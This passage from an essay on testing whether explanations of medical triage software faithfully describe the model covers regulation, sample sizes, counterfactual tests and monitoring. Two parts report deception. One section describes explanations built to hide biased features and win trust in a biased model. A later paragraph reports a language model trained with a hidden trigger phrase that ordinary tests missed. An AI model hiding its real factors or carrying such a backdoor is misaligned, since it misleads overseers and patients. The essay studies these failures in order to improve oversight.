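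In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended giving clinicians a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute, which guidance cannot change. Software that fails the condition can still reach the market as a regulated device, so the rule does not make explanations compulsory. A 2022 White House blueprint called for explanations of how and why automated systems reach decisions, as Blackman and Veerapen note, but it was only a recommendation.

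"Basis" could mean the medical grounds for a recommendation or the facts the software actually used. Triage software might advise against admitting a patient because of severe asthma, but cite stable oxygen levels as the reason. A doctor could verify those levels, compare them with a clinical guideline and conclude that she had reviewed the basis independently, without learning that the software had relied on the asthma.

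## What would a fidelity check have to show?

None of these laws specifies what tests an explanation must pass before an overseer may rely on it. Six requirements follow from the oversight tasks. The explanation must match the model in the cases where mistakes matter, predict what changing an input would do, and name the factors behind the output, including unwelcome ones. The range of cases it covers must be known, it must change when the model's behaviour changes, and its intended reader must be able to use it. Researchers have argued for several of these requirements separately, but no single source gives the whole list.

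A check also needs a definite claim to test. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with the notices in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. One bank proposed picking a fixed number of reasons, those with the highest average contribution on a version of SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others open.

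Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a "Validity Case" for each claim an institution relies on. It sets out which uses the evidence permits and what follows if the evidence fails, such as a narrower use or a review of past decisions. The proposal is meant for claims about people, such as the claim that a job applicant lacks diligence because a model predicts they will resign early. The same format would suit claims about a model. A Validity Case for the claim "The software refers severe patients who do not have asthma" would permit a doctor to use the explanation only for those patients.

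### Matching the model where mistakes matter

The rule "refer if severe" agrees with the triage software on 97% of patients but is wrong about every severe asthmatic. If a tester draws 59 patients at random, the chance that none is a severe asthmatic is 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17%. In that case, the rule would get a perfect score. A typical draw would include one or two severe asthmatics, and the tester might accept a score of 97% or 98% as good enough.

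The tester therefore has to examine severe asthmatics separately, which takes more of them than the hospital has. If an explanation disagrees with the model on a share p of a group, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Showing with 95% confidence that the explanation and the model disagree in fewer than 5% of cases takes 59 cases without a single disagreement, because if the rate were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 59 cases would be just under 5%. Thirty such cases would show only that the rate is below about 9.5%. Severe asthmatics are 3% of patients, so finding 59 of them would take nearly 2,000 records. In the invented model, one severe asthmatic would be enough, because they all have the same record. Real records contain many more facts, so the model may treat two patients in the same group differently.

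Such a strict test also rejects good explanations. One that is wrong about only 1% of the group would fail it 45% of the time. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one disagreement needs 93 cases.

Editing records is an easier way to get test cases. Adding asthma to the records of the 170 severe patients who do not have it gives 170 cases, and if the explanation predicted all of them, p would be below about 1.7%. But this figure applies to edited records, and real asthmatics may differ in other ways, such as the drugs they take.

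Existing subgroup tests show that the problem is real. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* reports that fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average, in a study whose data included 21,139 intensive-care patients. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) warns that such a gap could lead a doctor to make systematically worse decisions for one group. But the first study did not test combinations of characteristics, because the groups would have been too small, and testing one characteristic at a time can hide a failure among severe patients who have asthma. The severity rule has a fidelity of 0% for these patients, but if one in eight mild patients has asthma, its fidelity is still 85% for all severe patients and 77% for all asthmatics.

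*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* suggests another way to avoid relying on an average. The tester sets a maximum acceptable error for a local explanation and counts the patients whose explanations exceed it. This distinguishes a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, though someone still has to identify the patients with the terrible ones.

Fidelity also depends on when doctors look at explanations. Suppose they look only when they disagree with the software and, as before, are right about 95% of patients of every kind. They would disagree with it on 154 of 2,000 patients, 57 of them severe asthmatics. The severity rule's fidelity would be 97% over all patients but 63% over the 154 whose explanations doctors read. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) deals with a similar problem in engineering, where a surrogate picks the most promising of many designs. The paper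 recommends auditing the surrogate on the designs it picks, because other audits can greatly understate the risk.

### Predicting what a change would do

An overseer who wants to know whether asthma changed the model's output needs an explanation that correctly predicts the output for altered records as well as real ones. The severity rule implies that adding or removing asthma never changes the output. This is true for the 800 mild patients but false for all 200 severe ones, so the rule is right about the effect of asthma for only 80% of patients.

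Testing changes is therefore a much more sensitive check. If the tester reverses the asthma entry in the records of 59 random patients, the fault will show up as long as at least one patient is severe. The chance that none is severe is 0.8⁵⁹, or about two in a million, compared with a 17% chance that 59 unaltered records include no severe asthmatic.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether open language models could stand in for closed ones, and found a similar gap between agreement on outputs and agreement on how outputs change. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.72 for their answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

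Some of the agreement on answers arose because both models tended to be right. For one pair, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, agreement was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was "false". When both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap between answers and deletions could reverse. A surrogate of a medical model may likewise score well because most cases are easy and both models get them right.

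Infidelity scores and deletion tests already provide evidence about how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. But they lack an agreed set of input changes that are realistic for the patients in question and large enough to matter to a doctor.

### Naming unwelcome factors

A developer may have reasons to leave a factor out of an explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still omit the features people would object to, provided the other features contain enough information to reconstruct them. In their experiment on bail decisions, such an explanation made legal experts 9.8 times as likely to trust the biased model. *Fairwashing* (2019) is named after a related practice, in which a surrogate matches a model closely but treats groups much more equally than the model does.

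A tester can detect such an omission by changing the omitted feature, but not by comparing outputs. Under Sullivan's elimination rule, removing a supposedly irrelevant feature should leave the output unchanged. If the explanation is for an overseer, the tester should apply this rule to every recorded fact it leaves out, trying each value the fact could take and looking for changes in the output. The explanation must also give the direction of each factor's effect.

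A fidelity check should cover more than sensitive characteristics such as race, sex and age, because other features can be more strongly associated with misleading explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, looked for the features most often associated with highly misleading explanations. In income data, race, sex and age made almost no difference to the risk, but education level was associated with a risk 1.6 times as high. In breast cancer data, radiation therapy was associated with a risk 1.83 times as high.

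The hardest cases are factors that testers cannot easily change separately, such as a patient's position on an X-ray, and factors that nobody recorded.

### Knowing where the explanation stops

A local explanation can be true and still reveal very little about the model. Suppose each patient record contains 20 yes-or-no facts, so there are 1,048,576 possible records. A counterfactual such as "this patient would have been referred without asthma" gives the software's output for only two of them, while a rule such as "the software never refers anyone with asthma" gives it for half.

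In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that several common kinds of explanation are not informative without further guarantees about the model or the explanation. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with both the explanation and the output form a less complex set than the models consistent with the output alone. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree. These explanations become informative if the developer guarantees that the model is simple in certain ways, or in some cases that the explanation holds throughout a region around the patient. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations without such guarantees would satisfy the EU AI Act.

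This is a strong reason to demand a range, but "not informative" here means not informative about the model as a whole. A doctor deciding about one patient may need only the counterfactual.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* shows how to look for a range by running the model. The method tests a box of inputs around the patient. If the explanation holds up, it tries a box twice as wide, and if not, a smaller one. Its most promising version searches hardest around the inputs where the explanation has done worst. With simple random sampling, if the explanation is close to its worst in a share q of the box, the chance that Q runs miss all of those inputs is at most

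e^(−qQ).

For a share of 1%, 300 runs bring this down to about 5%.

A fidelity check also needs to report the size of the region the explanation covers, since an explanation that covers a single patient cannot be wrong about any other patient. It needs to define "near" as well. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found, on images of the eye, that a surrogate's fidelity could depend on the distance measure. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting explanations that includes both the neighbourhood and the known failures.

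A doctor won't consult a technical report about each patient, so the software has to warn her. If testers have confirmed "refer if severe" only for patients without asthma, the software could withhold that rule whenever a record lists asthma. But if a hospital doesn't ask about asthma, the record won't list it, and the software will show the rule for patients it doesn't fit.

### Keeping up with the model

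Suppose the developers retrain the triage software so that it refers severe asthmatics. The rule "refer if severe" is now exactly right, and the warning that the software never refers anyone with asthma is false. Developers therefore have to produce new explanations for each version and repeat the check.

Some existing tests replace what a model has learned with random numbers to see whether the explanation method responds to the model at all. That change is far larger than the retraining here, which affected 3% of patients. A more useful test would run the method on two versions of the model with a known, small difference and check whether the explanations differ accordingly.

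*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* treats a passed audit as a licence that ends when the model is retrained. If the model stays the same but the cases change, the licence weakens by an amount that can be calculated. In the simplest setting, the rate of disagreement can rise by no more than the share of cases that has shifted. For example, if severe asthmatics go from 3% to 10% of patients and the mix is otherwise the same, the severity rule's rate of disagreement also rises from 3% to 10%, and this 7-point rise is the most the limit allows.

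Monitoring can supply evidence between audits. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes certifying a "competence envelope", the range of conditions in which both a model's predictions and its explanations meet set standards. The system should decline to answer outside that range. The paper tests this on a model that predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages people would forward widely. As the news changed between January and May, the predictions became less reliable but the explanations hardly changed. Cutting the training data from 4,000 messages to 300 made the explanations diverge much further from their reference, while the measure of prediction reliability stayed almost the same. Checking only the predictions or only the explanations would therefore have missed some of the problems.

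However, this experiment measured how far explanations had moved from a reference. It did not test whether the reference was right, so an explanation that had always omitted asthma would look stable.

### A reader who can use it

*Unifying VXAI* (2025) divides explanation into two stages. A method first produces information about the model, and a person then interprets it. Either stage can fail. For instance, the linear fit gives the right decisions, but a doctor who sees it only as a bar chart may misread it.

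A fidelity check should test what readers understand rather than ask whether they are satisfied. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used an assistant that taught chess and argues that most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. A better test gives doctors the explanation but not the model, and asks them whether the model's decision would change if a record were altered. A doctor who guesses has a 3% chance of getting five questions in a row right, so a few questions can rule out guessing. Showing that her error rate is below 5% would again take 59 correct answers in a row.

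Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation adds no information for an ideal decision-maker, which is another reason to test real readers. Simulatability experiments come closest to what is needed, but they would have to test doctors, using the same groups of patients used to measure the explanation's fidelity.

### One patient or a pattern across patients?

An explanation can be good enough for overriding one output but useless for finding a systematic fault, or the other way round. "The software would have referred this severely ill patient if she did not have asthma" is all her doctor needs to override the output, but it doesn't show how the software treats other patients. "The software never refers anyone with asthma" exposes the fault, but the doctor of a mildly ill patient with asthma could wrongly infer that asthma was why the software did not refer that patient.

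| Requirement | To override one output | To find a systematic fault |
|---|---|---|
| Match the model | On patients like this one | On every group where a mistake would be serious |
| Predict changes | To this patient's record | Across many patients, including how the effect varies |
| Name the factors | Those that could reverse this output | Those that matter for anyone, however rarely |
| Known range | Whether it includes this patient | Which kinds of patients it leaves out |
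| Change with the model | Produced from the version now in use | Comparable from one version to the next |
| Usable | By a doctor in a few minutes | By safety staff with time and data |

Checking many groups for faults takes more patients per group than checking one. If testers examine 20 groups of 59 patients each, and the explanation is wrong for 5% of the patients in every group, about one group will show no disagreements by chance. To be 95% confident that the explanation is wrong for less than 5% of patients in all 20 groups, testers need 117 patients in each group with no disagreements.

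A single score would conceal these differences. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) combines two properties of explanations into a "Trust Score". The underlying tests were useful because they revealed that SHAP had given every feature a score of zero when explaining a nearly perfect model of food security in Madagascar. But a high stability score cannot make up for an explanation that is wrong about severe asthmatics, so an overseer needs to see the results separately.

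### If people test the model enough, do they still need an explanation?

Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanations of black-box models with verification, in which qualified experts compare a model's predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes. The sample-size calculations seem to support this proposal. Anyone who can run the model on dozens of altered records will see directly how it treats asthma, so the explanation appears redundant.

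This is largely right for a hospital deciding whether to keep using the software, provided that the experts report results for severe asthmatics separately. But the testers still have to tell doctors what they found, and a summary of many runs, such as "The software never refers anyone with asthma", is itself a post-hoc explanation. A doctor could instead rerun the software on an altered copy of her own patient's record, if the hospital's system allows it and she knows which fact to change.

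An explanation can also make testing faster. Checking whether the software is right about severe asthmatics may take months of follow-up, because the hospital has to learn what care those patients needed. Comparing an explanation with the software takes only computer time, and if the explanation names asthma, staff know whose outcomes to collect first. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that every type of explanation it tested reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case benefit varied greatly between types. It left approximate and incorrect explanations, the kind at issue here, to future research.

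Shakhovska and colleagues go further and prove that some tests of predictions can never be enough. Their proof uses a feature that is absent from all the test data. For example, if a hospital has never seen an asthmatic, a version of the triage software that refers every severe patient and one that refers every severe patient except asthmatics will have identical accuracy and confidence on that hospital's patients, however these are measured. In a simulation, two such models performed identically until the missing feature appeared. Then the accuracy of one fell to 41%, while the other's stayed at 82%.

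They conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's internals, and that nobody can certify a closed model against such failures in advance. This is too strong if testers can choose their own inputs, because the theorem covers only results on data like the test data. Adding asthma to one severe patient's record would expose the difference. Their conclusion is more persuasive when nobody could guess which input would expose the failure. In another experiment, they trained a language model to give a planted response to a rare trigger phrase. Tests on ordinary messages did not reveal this behavior, but adding the phrase produced the planted response up to 99% of the time.

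### Does the check need the knowledge it is meant to supply?

This objection follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's point that only someone who already understood a model could judge whether an explanation of it was faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can lead to different conclusions.

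The objection holds for people who only read the explanation, but not for someone who can run the model, because comparing a prediction with an output requires no understanding of how the model produced it. The tester doesn't need to suspect asthma beforehand. With 20 yes-or-no facts per patient, running the model on 59 patients' original records and then changing each fact in turn takes 1,239 runs, and would almost certainly reveal that the severity rule is wrong about asthma. Changing every pair of facts too would take another 11,210 runs, which is still little work for a computer.

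The tester needs some knowledge, mostly of medicine. Unless someone knows that sending a severe asthmatic home is dangerous, nobody will insist on testing 59 such patients. Images and free text are harder to test because they have no list of facts to change. Any search of this kind may miss a fault that depends on a pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

Rival explanations are a more serious difficulty. Mukundan and colleagues show that if two accounts imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't decide between them. In the example of the inhaler that always accompanies asthma, deleting the inhaler from a record would show whether the model relies on it, but only if the tester thinks to delete it or routinely changes every entry. Passing a check therefore supports an explanation only against rivals that the check could have ruled out.

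### What a passed check leaves open

Even an explanation that met all six requirements would describe only the model. As Oh and Jin argue, it cannot also explain the disease, because testing reliability and faithfulness doesn't involve comparing how the model works with how the disease works.

Their argument holds even for a perfect model. Imagine two models that always predict correctly which pneumonia patients will die, each with a perfectly faithful explanation. One follows the steps of the disease, from infection to lack of oxygen to organ failure. The other reaches the same predictions from the tests and drugs that staff ordered. A scientist who knows only that her model is reliable and its explanation faithful cannot tell which of the two she has, so if she takes the explanation as an account of the disease, she can be right only by luck.

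Oh and Jin consider the reply that developers could build a model to follow the known causes of a disease. An explanation of that model might well describe the disease correctly, but only because the developers put their knowledge of the causes into the model. By this argument, even if low oxygen raises a model's risk score, a doctor cannot conclude from the explanation that giving oxygen would lower the patient's risk.

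A surrogate can closely match a good model and still predict outcomes poorly. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted real outcomes less accurately than the network and, in some cases, than a simple linear model trained on the same data. A hospital that wanted to use a surrogate in place of the original model would have to test it against patients' outcomes.

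Passing a fidelity check also does not show that a particular output is right. The triage software is right about 97% of patients, and "asthma prevents referral" describes its behaviour exactly. It is still wrong when it sends home a patient with severe pneumonia and asthma, and the doctor can recognise the mistake only because she knows that such patients need hospital care.
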